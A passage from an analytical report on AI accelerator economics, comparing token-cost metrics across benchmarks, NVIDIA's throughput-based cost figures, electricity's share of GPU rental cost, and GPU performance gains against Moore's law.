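Token costs from different benchmarks are harder to compare. On the same model, the throughput per GPU that SemiAnalysis reports for the GB200 is 99 times the Endpoints result for the newer GB300. This is probably because SemiAnalysis counts all tokens, including the long histories that agents send with each request, while Endpoints counts only the tokens the model generates. A forecaster who mixed the two would calculate a very large change in cost that didn't come from the hardware.

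Some published cost figures don't include prices. NVIDIA calculates relative cost per token as the reciprocal of throughput, and states that token cost is not an official MLPerf metric. On that basis, software updates that raised the GB300's throughput on DeepSeek-R1 2.77-fold cut its cost per token by 64%. This calculation is reasonable for an owner whose hardware and running costs stayed the same, but would be wrong for comparing two chips with different prices.

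Electricity is usually a small part of the cost. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 3.15 kilowatts provisioned for each Vera Rubin GPU would cost 25 cents an hour, or 6% of the hypothetical $4.20 rental price. Efficiency matters much more to a company that cannot get more power for its site, because the gain per watt limits how much computing it can add. A cheap but inefficient chip may be a bad purchase for that company.

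### Comparison with Moore's law

The estimated speed gain of 1.6 to 1.9 times a year is faster than Moore's law, an independent hardware trend of 1.41 times a year, but rising prices could easily cancel the difference. At a speed gain of 1.68 times a year, performance per dollar improves faster than Moore's law only if the price per GPU rises by less than 19% a year. Across the full range of speed gains, this limit is between 13% and 35%. Likewise, if power per GPU rises faster than these limits, performance per watt improves more slowly than Moore's law.

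In the example with invented prices, performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.20 a year and would take almost four years to double, compared with two years for transistor counts. The two rates are compatible because Moore's law does not cover software, number formats or the price of a finished GPU. Software and number formats affect MLPerf speeds, and the GPU's price affects rental prices.

A trend based on manufacturers' specifications would overstate the GB300's gain over the GB200 for a company running language models. The GB300 has 1.5 times the GB200's peak four-bit speed, but it was only about 1.3 times as fast in the offline inference tests and barely faster in the interactive ones. Such a trend could also understate the gain in a year when most of the improvement comes from software.
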